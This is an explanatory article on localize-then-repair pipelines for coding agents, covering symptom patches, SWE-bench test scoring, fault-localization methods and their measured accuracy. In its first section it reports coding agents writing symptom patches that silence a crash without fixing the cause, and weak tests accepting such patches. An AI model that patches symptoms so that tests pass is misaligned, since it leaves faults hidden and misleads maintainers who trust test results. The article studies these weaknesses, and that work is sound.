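# Localize-then-repair pipelines for coding agents: does fixing the location prevent symptom patches?

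## What is a localize-then-repair pipeline, and what is a symptom patch?

Automated program repair is the branch of software engineering that tries to fix bugs with software. A repair tool takes a faulty program and some evidence of the bug, usually a failing test or a user's bug report, and produces a patch, which is a set of edits to the source code. Large language models have greatly changed the field, and a common task today is to resolve an issue (a bug report or feature request) filed against a real project with thousands of files.

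A localize-then-repair pipeline, or staged pipeline, tries to fix a bug in three stages that always run in the same order. Localization narrows the codebase to the few files, functions or lines likely to contain the bug. Repair gives a language model this code along with the issue and asks for a patch, often for dozens of candidates. Validation runs tests on the candidates, drops those that do badly and picks one to submit. *On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair* (Sepidband, Pham and Hemmati, 2026) describes this sequence as typical of program repair, and the recent systems it reviews include two from 2024, Agentless and AutoCodeRover, that apply the sequence with language models. In Agentless, which *AGENTLESS* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024) presents as a deliberately plain design, the model never decides what to do next. In the system described in *AutoCodeRover*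 (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2024), the model picks its own code searches until it settles on the suspect locations, and a second model agent then writes the patch. A free agent, by contrast, is a model that chooses its own sequence of searches, edits and test runs from start to finish.

Localizing first is appealing because codebases are large and most fixes are small. In SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark of real issues from Python projects, the average codebase has 438,000 lines, and the developers' fix changes about 33 of them (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023). A model that starts from the right function has far less code to search. But a pipeline could find the right place and still make the wrong change.

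### Fault and failure

A small program makes the difference concrete. A shop keeps its prices in a text file, one to a line, and wants the sum.

```python
def parse_price(text):
    if text.isdigit():
        return int(text)
    return None                       # "1,200" ends up here

def total(texts):
    amount = 0
    for text in texts:
        amount += parse_price(text)   # crashes on None
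    return amount

def load_total(path):                 # the loader
    with open(path) as file:
        return total([line.strip() for line in file])

def test_total():
    load_total("prices.txt")          # passes if total() does not crash
```

Suppose the file contains 950 and 1,200. The comma makes the digit check fail, so `parse_price()` returns `None`, Python's marker for "no value". `total()` then tries to add `None` to a number, and the program crashes.

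The fault, or root cause, is the defect in the code that makes the program misbehave. In the price program, it is the missing rule for commas in `parse_price()`. The failure, or symptom, is the misbehaviour that somebody observes, here the crash in `total()`. *Causes and Effects in Computer Programs* calls the link between them an infection. When the defective code runs, it can leave a wrong value in the program's state, and that value travels through the execution until it causes a failure. In the price program, the infection is the `None`. It passes from one function to another before anything visible happens, so the error message points at `total()`. A file without commas never triggers the fault.

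A patch can break this chain at any link. A root-cause fix removes the fault, so other inputs that would have triggered it also work. A symptom patch stops the observed failure but leaves the fault in place. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) lists symptom patches that its instructions forbid a coding agent to write: catching an exception and ignoring it, clamping or defaulting an output to mask a bad computation, and special-casing the failing example. An example of special-casing is a line in `parse_price()` that returns 1200 when the text is exactly "1,200" and does nothing for "1,300".

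Agents do write symptom patches. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026) examined repairs for crashes in an operating-system kernel and found patches that stopped the crash without fixing its cause. Some returned early, before execution reached the check that would have reported the problem. Others overwrote a variable with a valid value where the code should have reported an error.

People also write symptom patches. Böhme, Soremekun and colleagues (2017), in *Where Is the Bug and How Is It Fixed?*, gave 12 practitioners, nearly all of them professional developers, 27 real bugs from two C programs, `find` and `grep`, with a failing test for each bug. Of the 290 patches the participants wrote, 282 (97%) made the test pass, but only 182 (63%) passed code review. Of the 108 rejected patches, 60 broke something that had worked before, 22 were incomplete, 19 treated the symptom (for example, by deleting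 an assertion to stop it from failing) and 7 changed something they should have left alone, such as a third-party library.

Most of the wrong patches were wrong for some reason other than treating a symptom, so these counts help to keep the terms separate. It can still be hard to tell a symptom patch from an incomplete fix. One bug in `find` broke searches for files younger than a given age and searches for files older than it, and one rejected patch repaired only the "younger" case. Such a patch addresses part of the real cause, but other inputs still trigger the rest of the fault. Counting incomplete fixes as symptom patches would raise the total from 19 to 41 out of 108.

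### How SWE-bench scores a patch

Code review of this kind is slow, and repair research mostly relies on tests. A plausible patch is one that passes the available tests, whether or not it is correct. Zhang and colleagues call a plausible patch correct if it conforms to the developers' intent and overfitting if it does not. (The earlier *Characterizing Developer Use of Automatically Generated Patches* (2019) uses "plausible" only for patches that give right outputs on every tested input and a wrong output on some other input.) A symptom patch that passes the tests is normally an overfitting patch. But an overfitting patch is not always a symptom patch, because it may remove the fault and damage some untested feature.

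SWE-bench scores patches on plausibility. Jimenez and colleagues began with about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed code changes, from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue, changed the project's test files and turned at least one test from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks. For each task, the model receives the issue text and the code from before the developers' fix. The evaluation program then adds the developers' new tests to a fresh copy of that code, applies the model's patch and runs the tests.

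OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the two lists of tests that decide whether a patch succeeds. The FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail on the old code and pass once the developers' fix is in, so they check whether the issue is resolved. The PASS_TO_PASS tests pass both before and after the fix, and they check that a patch hasn't broken anything else. The model is not shown either list. A patch succeeds only if it passes every test on both lists, and the resolve rate is the share of issues with a successful patch. Many results use a subset of the benchmark, either Lite, which has 300 tasks chosen to be more self-contained, or Verified, which has 500 tasks that human annotators screened for clear descriptions and fair tests.

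The score doesn't depend on where the patch edits the code. Jimenez and colleagues list the freedom to depart from the developers' solution among the benchmark's features. No one reads the patch to check what it does to the cause. The median task has one FAIL_TO_PASS test and 51 PASS_TO_PASS tests. Those 51 already passed with the fault in the code, so they can hardly reveal that it is still there, which usually leaves a single test to distinguish a real fix from a symptom patch.

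That test can fall short in two ways, which *SWE-ABS* (2026) calls coverage gaps and semantic blind spots. A semantic blind spot arises when a test runs the relevant code but accepts superficially correct behaviour. The test in the price program has one, since it runs all three functions but never checks the sum. A coverage gap arises when no test reaches the affected code. *Probe to Generate* (2026) gives an example from the web framework Django, where a complete fix had to change `escape()` and also adapt `urlize()`, which processes web links further downstream. The developers' test checked only the output of `escape()`, so a patch without the second change still passed. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points out that the scoring procedure runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their fix. This widens the coverage gaps.

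A fuller test can catch the same kind of mistake. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) describes a task in which a Claude model fixed how the astronomy library Astropy writes a table format but overlooked that the library must also read the table back in. The developers' patch handled both writing and reading, and the model's patch failed in testing.

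Estimates of how many wrong patches pass validation vary a good deal. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites two from earlier work. In a manual analysis of 251 patches from one GPT-4 agent, 12.75% were incorrect but passed. Across three systems on Verified, an average of 7.8% of plausible patches were incorrect but had been accepted because of a flaw in the validation process. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the strengthened tests of *SWE-ABS* rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed, or about 20%. That figure calls for caution, because the same paper reports that in 53 of 500 tasks, the new tests initially required some peculiarity of the reference patch. The developers revised or removed those tests before the main evaluation. All of these figures count wrong patches of every kind, so none is a rate of symptom patches.

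Tests also commonly reject good patches. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers reviewed 138 Verified tasks that one of the company's models did not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. One task from the code checker Pylint requires a function named `get_annotation`, but the issue never mentions that name. OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores because of these flaws and because of contamination. Every frontier model it probed could reproduce the developers' fix or details of the issue text for some tasks. Contamination matters for any study of localization because a model that remembers the developers' patch will make the right change in the right place with or without a pipeline.

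### Place against effect

*The Design Space of Bug Fixes and How Developers Navigate It*, by Murphy-Hill, Zimmermann and colleagues, distinguishes whether a bug fix is in the code that caused the bug from whether it fixes the cause or covers a symptom. Four patches to the price program show the four combinations. In this example, the developers' reference fix strips the comma in `parse_price()`.

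| | Removes the cause | Hides the failure |
|---|---|---|
| **In `parse_price()`, like the reference fix** | Strip the comma before the digit check. Sum: 2,150 | Return 0 instead of `None`. Sum: 950 |
| **Somewhere else** | Strip commas in the loader. Sum: 2,150, and legitimate if the loader should own the rule | Skip `None` in `total()`. Sum: 950 |

All four patches pass the test because none of them lets `total()` crash. The two on the right arguably leave the shop worse off than before, because a crash is easy to notice, while a sum of 950 looks normal and a price of 0 looks the same as a free item.

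The loader patch is harder to classify. It gives the right answer for this file, but whether it removes the cause depends on which component should handle commas. If the loader's job is to turn raw text into clean digits, then `parse_price()` was never at fault and the loader is the right place for the fix. If other parts of the program also pass raw text to `parse_price()`, the next "1,200" from a web form will produce another `None`. Working engineers face this choice regularly. One engineer interviewed by Murphy-Hill and colleagues had a program with at least four layers, in which the lowest reported disk space in kilobytes and the user interface at the top expected megabytes. He could correct the calculation at the bottom or divide by a thousand in any layer on the way up. The developers' patch therefore shows one correct location, but perhaps not the only one. Xia and colleagues give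 the same caveat about their own comparison of locations.

Better tests would sort these patches differently. A test that expects `load_total()` to return 2,150 rejects both patches in the right-hand column and accepts both on the left. A test that calls `parse_price("1,200")` directly and expects 1200 also rejects the left-hand loader patch, even though that patch produces the correct total. The second test appears to check only behaviour, but it also requires the fix to be in `parse_price`.

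A staged pipeline narrows the choice of rows in the table. Suppose localization correctly returns `parse_price()`, and an edit constraint, meaning anything that limits or steers the patch towards the located code, keeps the repair stage inside that function. This rules out the bottom row, which contains one symptom patch and one possibly legitimate fix. The repair stage can still make `parse_price()` return 0, which changes one word on a correctly located line and passes the test. The constraint might still help indirectly, if a model looking at `parse_price()` is more likely to notice the missing comma rule than one looking at the crash in `total()`. A location constraint can rule out patches by where they are made, but can it also rule them out by what they do?

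## How do these pipelines find the fault?

Fault localization long predates language models, and the older methods mostly use two kinds of evidence. Some run the tests and compare the code that failing and passing tests execute. Others treat the bug report as a search query and look for code with similar wording. A language model can also read the report and the code and name a location. Agentless combines this approach with a similarity search. In AutoCodeRover, a model runs its own searches through the code, and evidence from tests is optional.

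### Scoring code by the tests that run it

Spectrum-based fault localization (SBFL) starts from a simple idea: code is suspicious if failing tests run it and passing tests mostly don't. A tool runs the test suite, records which code each test executes, and keeps four counts for every function:

- `ef`: failing tests that run the function
- `nf`: failing tests that do not run it
- `ep`: passing tests that run it
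- `np`: passing tests that do not run it

A formula then turns the counts into a suspiciousness score. Zhang and Fan mention two established formulas, Tarantula and Ochiai.

```text
Tarantula = (ef / (ef + nf)) / ( ef / (ef + nf)  +  ep / (ep + np) )

Ochiai    = ef / sqrt( (ef + nf) × (ef + ep) )
```

Tarantula compares the share of failing tests that run the function with the share of passing tests that run it. The score is 0.5 when the two shares are equal and 1 when only failing tests run the function. Ochiai is the geometric mean of the share of failing tests that run the function and the share of tests running the function that fail. Neither formula uses the code itself.

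The price program shows what can go wrong. Suppose it has ten tests. One loads the file with "1,200" in it and fails. Another loads a file without commas and passes. The other eight call `parse_price()` directly on plain digits such as "950" and also pass. All ten tests run `parse_price()`, but only two run `total()`.

| Function | ef | nf | ep | np | Tarantula | Ochiai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
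| `parse_price()`, which has the fault | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| `total()`, which crashes | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| `load_total()`, which reads the file | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 0.90 | 0.71 |

For `total()`, Tarantula gives 1 / (1 + 1/9) = 0.90 and Ochiai gives 1 / √(1 × 2) = 0.71. For `parse_price()`, the results are 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.50 and 1 / √(1 × 10) = 0.32. Both formulas rank the faulty function last of the three, below the crash site. This happens because the eight direct tests run `parse_price()` on inputs that never trigger the fault, and each passing test lowers the function's score.

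Scoring lines instead of functions helps here. Only the failing test reaches the line `return None`, so that line scores 1.00 on both formulas and ranks first, ahead of the line that crashes. But this ranking is fragile. If one of the eight direct tests checked that `parse_price("abc")` returns `None`, the line's scores would fall to 0.90 and 0.71, tying it with the line that crashes.

More failing tests also help, though slowly. If somebody adds a failing test that calls `parse_price("1,200")` directly, Ochiai still ranks `total()` above `parse_price()`, by 0.50 to 0.43. After a second such test, for "1,300", Ochiai ranks `parse_price()` higher, by 0.50 to 0.41, but Tarantula still ranks `total()` higher, by 0.75 to 0.50. The ranking depends heavily on which tests people wrote.

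A more basic obstacle on SWE-bench is the lack of a failing test. Xia and colleagues point out that an issue arrives before the developers have written a test that triggers the bug, so the project has only its existing tests. Without a failing test, both formulas reduce to zero divided by zero, so a pipeline must get one before it can use SBFL on a new issue.

### Agentless: from the file tree to a few edit locations

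Agentless localizes the fault from the issue text and the code, without test evidence. It narrows the search in three steps, each of which shows the model more detail about less code.

The first step is to choose files. Agentless gives the model the repository's folder and file names as an indented tree and prompts it to list the most suspicious files. The prompt contains no code at this point, so a fault in a file with an uninformative name is easy to miss. To compensate, Agentless also searches by meaning. It prompts the model to list irrelevant folders, then splits the files in the remaining folders into chunks. An embedding model turns each chunk and the issue text into lists of numbers, so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. Agentless picks the files whose chunks are closest to the issue, merges them with the model's choices, and keeps three files.

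The second step chooses classes and functions. Agentless cuts each of the three files down to a skeleton, which has the headers of classes and functions, the fields of classes and some comments, but no function bodies. The skeleton of the price program would be little more than this:

```python
def parse_price(text):
def total(texts):
def load_total(path):
def test_total():
```

The model has to choose from these names using the issue text. If the issue reports a crash in `total()`, the name `total` matches it exactly. The skeleton doesn't show that `parse_price()` rejects commas, although a model might guess this from the function's name and the "1,200" in the issue.

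The third step restores the full code of the chosen classes and functions, and the model lists the places to edit, which can be lines, functions or whole classes. Agentless runs this step four times with some randomness in the model's output, then sends each of the four sets of edit locations to the repair stage separately.

Xia and colleagues measured how often the locations the developers edited were still included after each step. They used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on the 300 issues of SWE-bench Lite.

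| After choosing | Issues with the developers' location still included | Average code left |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 81.67% | 3,424 lines |
| Classes and functions | 58.33% | 698 lines |
| Edit locations, in each of the four samples | 48.33% to 49.67% | 165 to 213 lines |

The pipeline narrows a whole repository to about 180 lines, on average across the four samples, and any one sample includes the right location for about half of the issues. The largest loss occurs when the model picks classes and functions. It finds the right files for 245 issues but the right functions for only 175. *RepoNav* (2026) offers a reason why this step is hard: finding a file is one decision, but the model must then compare many candidate functions inside it.

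Giving the model complete files instead of skeletons made the loss worse, even though skeletons hide the code that would show which location is right. With complete files, the model kept the right location for 53.67% of issues, at about seven times the cost. The researchers suspect that the long input confused it. When they skipped the second step and went straight from files to edit locations, the figure was 47.00%. For the model they used, narrowing in stages worked better than reading everything at once, but this may not hold for later models, which handle long inputs better.

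The embedding similarity search also helps find the right file. The model's choice from the file tree alone included the right file for 78.67% of issues, and the embedding search alone did so for 70.33%. Together they reached 81.67%, so each found some files that the other missed.

Selecting more code doesn't always lead to more resolved issues. When the four samples were merged into one set, it included the developers' location for 56.33% of issues, in 342 lines of code. But with 40 candidate patches per issue in both cases, the repair model resolved 85 issues using the merged set and 96 using the four separate sets. Separate sets may help partly because each gives the model a different view of the problem.

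Many issues make the search easier by identifying the file that needs editing. Xia and colleagues read all 300 and found that about half do this, in the description or in an error trace, although fewer than 10% give the exact lines. Agentless and the systems they compared it with resolved the most issues when the description named the location in words, and the fewest when it contained no clue. On issues with no clue, several closed-source agents did better than Agentless, which the researchers attributed to the agents' more elaborate code search.

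### AutoCodeRover: searching in rounds

AutoCodeRover gives the model a set of commands for searching code. It first parses the repository into syntax trees, which represent code as nested classes, methods and statements. The model can then search by name for a class or method in the whole repository or a given file, or for a method in a given class. It can also search for a code fragment and get each match with the three lines before and after it.

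A search for a class returns only its signature, including its method names, because a whole class can run to hundreds of lines. A search for a method returns its full code. The model can therefore look through a class's contents and open only the methods that seem relevant.

Zhang and Fan have the model search in rounds. In each round, the model chooses one or more searches it considers necessary, and the program runs them and adds the results to what the model has already seen. The model then judges whether it understands the issue well enough to stop, and otherwise starts another round, up to a limit of ten. Once it understands the issue, it names the locations to change and passes them to the agent that writes the patch. This is a compromise between a single search, which may miss the cause, and retrieving everything the issue mentions, which can give the model too much code.

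A request to Django shows how one round leads to the next. The request is for an error message to include the invalid value that a user entered in a form field called `ModelChoiceField`. The model first looks up that class, the related class `ModelMultipleChoiceField`, and a method named `clean` that might do the validation. `ModelChoiceField` has no `clean` method, but its signature lists two methods not mentioned in the issue, `to_python` and `validate`, so the model opens both in the next round. `to_python` raises the error without including the value, while the related class already includes it. The model chooses `to_python` as the place to fix, and the resulting patch passes the developers' tests.

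The search starts from names in the issue, so the fault is hard to find when the issue has few names. Zhang and Fan ran AutoCodeRover three times on SWE-bench Lite with GPT-4 and looked at the best run for each issue. It edited the wrong file in 18.0% of issues, edited the right file but missed one or more of the right methods in 20.0%, and produced no usable patch in 6.7%. The issues they inspected with a wrong file or no patch named few files, classes or methods. Some had only a short example that reproduced the bug. A person could run that example and watch what happens, but AutoCodeRover searches by name and text.

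In some runs, the model also tried to use a search command that did not exist, such as one for finding a file, and did not always recover from the error.

### Did SBFL improve AutoCodeRover?

Zhang and Fan examined whether evidence from tests would fill the gap. Before the search began, they ran SBFL on the project and gave the model the five most suspicious methods, described as the output of an external analysis tool. They scored whole methods rather than lines because a language model can read a method of reasonable length. The model still did its own search, and it could look up any of the five methods or ignore them all.

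AutoCodeRover resolved 66 of the 300 issues in this setting, up from 57 without SBFL. Seven of the 66 were issues that none of the ordinary runs had resolved.

One of the seven, django-13964, shows how SBFL can help. The bug report describes data loss when a program saves one database record that refers to another. Its example uses two classes, `Product` and `Order`, which the reporter invented. Without SBFL, the model searched for these classes and ended up in one of Django's test files, where there was nothing to fix. With SBFL, it had five real Django methods to consider. It skipped the two with the highest scores and opened the ones ranked third and fifth, whose names matched the bug report's mention of related fields. The developers had fixed the bug in the third-ranked method, `_prepare_related_fields_for_save`.

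A program that automatically edited the top-ranked method would have changed `convert_uuidfield_value`, which converts identifiers. The tests supplied names that were missing from the issue, and the issue helped the model choose among them. Either source alone would probably have led the model to the wrong method.

The overall gain is harder to interpret because the experiment changed more than the localization. AutoCodeRover had the developers' tests for each issue, including those written for the fix. In practice, the tests for the fix don't exist when the issue arrives, and SWE-bench also uses them to score patches. AutoCodeRover used the same tests again during repair. Whenever a patch failed them, the patch-writing agent had to write another, with three rounds of validation, while the ordinary runs had no such retries.

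Retrying against the scoring tests would probably raise the number of resolved issues even if SBFL contributed nothing. The experiment did not include a run with retries but no SBFL, which would have separated the two effects. Three ordinary runs together resolved 78 issues, compared with 57 for one run, so results for a given issue also vary a good deal by chance. The django-13964 case is better evidence for SBFL than the total of nine extra issues, because the record of searches shows that the model opened a method it had found through the scores, but it is only one case.

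### Explaining each candidate before choosing

Both Agentless and AutoCodeRover can select code that is related to the failure but doesn't cause it. *RGFL* (Sepidband, Taherkhani et al., 2026) tries to reduce this error by having the model explain each candidate before ranking any.

In an example from Astropy, a user can choose how numbers should look when exporting a table, but the choice works only for some formats and has no effect in HTML. Agentless picked two functions, one that sets up the HTML writer and one that processes the table for output. Both involve HTML tables, but neither is where the program should apply the user's choice. The fault was in a third function, `HTML.write`, which builds the table without the usual formatting step. The developers fixed it by adding two missing lines of setup there.

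RGFL (for "reasoning-guided fault localization") keeps most of Agentless but replaces its method for ranking files and functions. It starts with the files that Agentless shortlisted. The model receives one file at a time with the bug report, and explains what the file does and whether it may be related to the bug. In a separate request, the model receives all the explanations and ranks the files. RGFL then repeats this process for every function, class and global variable in the top three files. In the Astropy case, the explanation of `HTML.write` described how the function bypasses the formatting step, and the final selection included the function.

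On the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified, with both systems using Gemini 2.5 Pro, RGFL ranked the right file first for 85% of issues and Agentless for 71.4%. The gap was much larger for finding the code to change within files. RGFL picked exactly the set of functions, classes and variables that the developers changed for 69% of issues, compared with 36% for Agentless. Better file ranking explains little of this gap, because the figure rose only from 36% to 41% when Sepidband and colleagues changed just the file step.

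How the system uses the explanations to rank files also matters. Ranking files by the similarity between embeddings of the explanations and of the bug report put the right file first for only 64.4% of issues, worse than plain Agentless. RGFL costs about $4.40 per issue, 3.7 times the cost of Agentless.

More accurate localization led to more resolved issues. Agentless resolved 258 of the 500 issues, RGFL's file ranking raised this to 279, and adding its function ranking brought it to 291. The number resolved rose by only about an eighth, although the share of issues for which localization identified exactly the right functions nearly doubled.

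### How accurate is localization in 2026?

Finding the right file is now close to routine on the standard benchmarks. Sepidband and colleagues compared several systems, including the free coding agent OpenHands, on SWE-bench Verified.

| System and model | Right file among the top three | Exactly the right functions, classes and variables |
|---|---|---|
| AutoCodeRover, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.8% | 43% |
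| Agentless, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90% | 36% |
| OpenHands, Claude 4 Sonnet | 92.2% | 64% |
| RGFL, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.8% | 69% |

The systems use different models, and AutoCodeRover's is older than the others, so the table can't show which design is best. The function column counts even one extra function as a miss, so the 36% for Agentless isn't comparable with its 58.33% on Lite, where extra functions didn't count against it. Even so, three of the four systems find the right file for at least 90% of issues, and none gets the functions exactly right for more than 69%.

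Lines are even harder to locate. Sepidband and colleagues examined the 209 issues that RGFL failed to resolve. The selected code had a wrong file in 28 of them, a wrong function, class or variable in 111, and a wrong line in 175. Most of these issues had errors at more than one level. In 21 issues, all the locations were right and the patch still failed.

Wrong lines did not necessarily cause most of the failures. The researchers did not report how often the lines were wrong in the 291 issues that RGFL resolved, and a correct patch can change different lines from the developers' patch. In a more direct test, they gave RGFL the files the developers had changed, which resolved 14 of the 28 issues with a wrong file. Adding the developers' functions resolved 29 of the 111 issues with a wrong function. Adding their lines as well resolved 33 of the 175 issues with a wrong line and left 142 unresolved.

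More precise localization sometimes made repair worse. The researchers took 70 issues that the repair model had failed to resolve when given the right functions, and gave it only the right files instead. It resolved nine of them. One required a new Django method with an optional argument called `alias`. Given the whole file, the model copied the pattern of the surrounding code and included the argument, which it had left out when focused on the selected functions.

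Another way to judge localization is to ask whether the system found all the code a programmer would need to read. *SWE-Explore* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) built a benchmark for this from 848 issues in 203 repositories. For each issue, the researchers collected at least two successful runs by strong coding agents and kept the lines that all the runs had read. A model then proposed a few additions, and the researchers checked the result by hand. The benchmark compares the final set of lines with the five regions of code that the system under test returns as most relevant.

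Five general coding agents running GPT-5.4, including Claude Code and Codex, found 64% to 68% of the relevant files but only 14% to 19% of the relevant lines. These percentages measure something different from the 90% above. The code counted as relevant averages 1,578 lines per issue across 4.3 files, while the developers' patch changes 1.4 files. Five regions of 50 lines each could cover at most 16% of those lines, so an agent can find the fault and still score low.

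In one issue from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, for example, a function that scores clusters multiplies two large integers, and the product overflows. The reference code is 21 lines in the function's file and five lines in a test file. AutoCodeRover localized the fault successfully, returning a single region that included the faulty line. But the benchmark credited it with only half of the files and 38% of the lines, because it did not return the test file and its region covered only the first 10 of the 21 lines.

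On average across the benchmark, 68% of the lines AutoCodeRover returned were relevant, more than for any other system, but it found only 28% of the relevant files. To test whether this affects repair, Zhang and colleagues hid all code outside the regions each system had returned for 150 issues, then asked a fixed repair agent for a patch. The agent resolved 44.7% of issues with AutoCodeRover's regions and 59.7% with the reference code. With regions from CoSIL, a localizer that searches a graph of connections in the code, it resolved 59.3%. CoSIL had found 79% of the relevant lines, and in the scikit-learn case it found them by returning whole files.

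Another experiment on SWE-Explore removed parts of the reference code at random. On an easier set of issues, the resolve rate stayed low when half of the relevant regions were visible and jumped when three quarters were. Beyond that point, adding irrelevant code made little difference. Leaving out relevant code therefore did more harm than including irrelevant code. The Agentless result suggests the opposite, since merging four sets of locations reduced the number of resolved issues. But that result came from an older model, and merging also lost the variety of four separate attempts.

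*CONTEXTBENCH* (2026) uses human judgement to define the code a system should find. For each of 1,136 issues, developers traced the functions, classes and data that the reference patch depends on. The issues are deliberately difficult, and many require edits in several distant files. On a subset of 500 issues, five systems, all using GPT-5, found between 61% and 73% of the relevant files. They found 46% to 61% of the relevant lines, but only 20% to 32% of the lines they gathered were relevant. Irrelevant code is therefore the larger problem in this benchmark, whereas SWE-Explore's limit of five regions mostly reveals missing code.

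Agentless found the smallest share of the relevant code at every level. It found 33% of the relevant classes and functions, while mini-SWE-agent, a simple free agent that searches with ordinary shell commands, found 65%. Yet Agentless resolved almost as many issues, 45.2% compared with 47.2%. The models also often inspected relevant code during a run but then did not rely on it for the patch.

Some of the accuracy on these benchmarks may also come from familiarity with the projects. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) describes an experiment that changed how the repositories in SWE-bench Verified look to an agent without changing what the code does. The share of issues resolved fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, depending on the model. Agents also needed more actions, and more than 80% of the extra actions went into exploring the code and locating the fault rather than editing or testing.

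SWE-Explore has a similar hint. On the easier issues, a repair agent that could see none of the relevant code did better than one that could see a quarter of it. Zhang and colleagues think it plausible that the model recalls the fix from memory when it has only the issue, but reasons from incomplete evidence when it also has a fragment of the code. The effect disappeared on harder issues.

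## What keeps the patch inside the located code?

Localization produces a list of files, functions or lines. This list affects the repair stage's patch only if the pipeline uses it. Pipelines can turn the list into an edit constraint in three main ways.

One way to keep the patch inside the located code is to show the model only that code. The model is then unlikely to edit anything else, because it would have to guess or remember what the other code looks like. Another way is to show the model more code but tell it where to edit, which relies on the model following instructions. The strictest way, and the only one that guarantees the patch stays inside the located code, is to have software check the finished patch and reject any change outside that code.

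Some older repair methods can keep the patch inside the located code automatically. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues describe earlier work that assumed the faulty statements were already known and prompted a language model to patch only those. If a tool just replaces those statements with the model's answer, the patch can't change any other code. Agentless and AutoCodeRover have to find the faulty code first and often get it wrong, so a firm constraint would be riskier for them, and both use looser ones.

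### Agentless: a window of code and a text match

Agentless mainly limits what the repair model sees. The model receives the issue text and, for each edit location, the located lines plus the ten lines before and after them. If the location is a class on lines 40 to 78, the model receives lines 30 to 88. When there are several locations, Agentless joins the excerpts with "..." to mark the missing code.

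The extra lines are meant to help the model understand the code, but they also give it more code to edit. In the price program from the first section, `parse_price()` takes up the first four lines. Adding ten lines extends the window to line 14, so it includes all of `total()` and the loader. The repair model could therefore write any of the four patches in the earlier table, even though localization picked only `parse_price()`. In a real project with longer functions, the same ten lines might reach only part of a neighbouring function.

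The model writes its patch as search-and-replace edits, a format that Agentless borrows from the coding assistant Aider. Each edit quotes some existing code and gives the code that should replace it. A root-cause fix for the price program could look like this:

```text
File: prices.py

Search:
    if text.isdigit():
        return int(text)

Replace with:
    text = text.replace(",", "")
    if text.isdigit():
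        return int(text)
```

Agentless finds the lines the model quoted from the file and replaces them with the new ones. Xia and colleagues chose this format because a small edit costs less than rewriting the whole window and gives the model fewer chances to make things up. The format also catches misquoted code, because the search text then matches nothing and the edit can't be applied.

However, the match doesn't check the location. Xia and colleagues describe matching the search text against the whole original file and mention no step that rejects matches outside the window, so an edit could apply anywhere its quoted text occurs. Edits stay in the window mainly because a model can't reliably quote code it hasn't seen. But a model that has memorized a popular library might quote unseen code correctly, and a short quote such as `return None` could match a line in the wrong function. Searching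 for the quoted text only inside the window would prevent edits outside it.

### Do narrow windows make better patches?

Xia and colleagues compared three methods of passing locations to the repair model on the 300 issues of SWE-bench Lite. The model generated 40 candidate patches per issue with each method, and Agentless chose one of the 40 to submit.

| Locations given to the repair model | Developers' location included | Lines of located code | Issues resolved | Average repair cost |
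|---|---|---|---|---|
| One set, 40 patches | 50.67% | 189 | 88 | $0.22 |
| Four sets merged into one, 40 patches | 56.33% | 342 | 85 | $0.24 |
| Four separate sets, 10 patches each | 48.33% to 49.67% per set | 165 to 213 per set | 96 | $0.29 |

The merged set included the developers' location in 169 issues, 17 more than the single set did, but the model resolved three fewer issues with it. Better coverage therefore brought no visible gain when it came with almost twice as much code. The result doesn't show that wide windows do harm, because a difference of three issues in 300 could easily be due to chance.

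The four separate sets resolved 11 more issues than the merged set. Better coverage can't explain this, since the merged set contains every location in the separate sets. The separate sets are each narrower than the merged set, but together they are also more varied. Comparing them with the single set roughly separates these two effects, because the single set is about as narrow as each of the four but has no variety. It resolved 88 issues, so variety seems to account for most of the gain and narrowness for little of it.

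Drawing patches from different sets also helped with only a few patches. Agentless resolved 80 issues with one patch from each of the four sets, and the other 36 patches per issue added only 16 more.

A later model that handles long inputs better than GPT-4o may have less need for a narrow window.

### Agentless Mini: the whole file as the window

Agentless Mini leaves most of the localization to the repair model. In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) built it for a Llama model that they had trained with reinforcement learning to fix issues. The pipeline selects only files, and the repair model receives their full text and decides which functions and lines to change.

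With this pipeline, the trained model resolved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 38.8% for Agentless with GPT-4o. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the wider window, because the models differ and Agentless Mini sampled 500 patches per issue, compared with Agentless's 40.

Wei and colleagues also ran the repair step alone, giving each model the files that the developers had changed and one attempt. Even with the right files and nearly all its edits in the correct format, the trained model resolved only 34.8% of issues. The original Llama model resolved 5.4%, largely because it wrote just 12.2% of its edits in the correct format.

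An early training problem shows how strongly the code in a prompt can affect what a model edits. At first, the training examples contained only files that the developers had changed, and models trained on them learned to edit every file in the prompt. The researchers corrected this by adding relevant files that needed no change. A model that edits every file it is shown would, in a pipeline that passes on several candidate files, change the wrong ones along with the right one.

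### AutoCodeRover: a narrow target and a wide view

AutoCodeRover gives its patch-writing agent the issue and the full record of the search as well as the suspect locations. The record contains every search command, the code it returned and the first agent's analysis of that code. The patch-writing agent fetches the exact code at the suspect locations, then writes a patch using that code and anything else relevant in the record.

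The earlier Django example, where an error message left out the invalid value, shows why the wider view can help. The fix belonged in `to_python`, but the pattern for it came from a different class, `ModelMultipleChoiceField`. AutoCodeRover's patch put the value directly into the message, while the developers passed it to the error object as a parameter, with a similar effect. A prompt with only `to_python` and a few lines around it might not have contained an example to copy.

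*PatchPilot* (2025) describes a design with the same aim. Its localization stage returns the suspected root cause and related code that the repair stage will need. A model then plans the patch in several steps before writing it.

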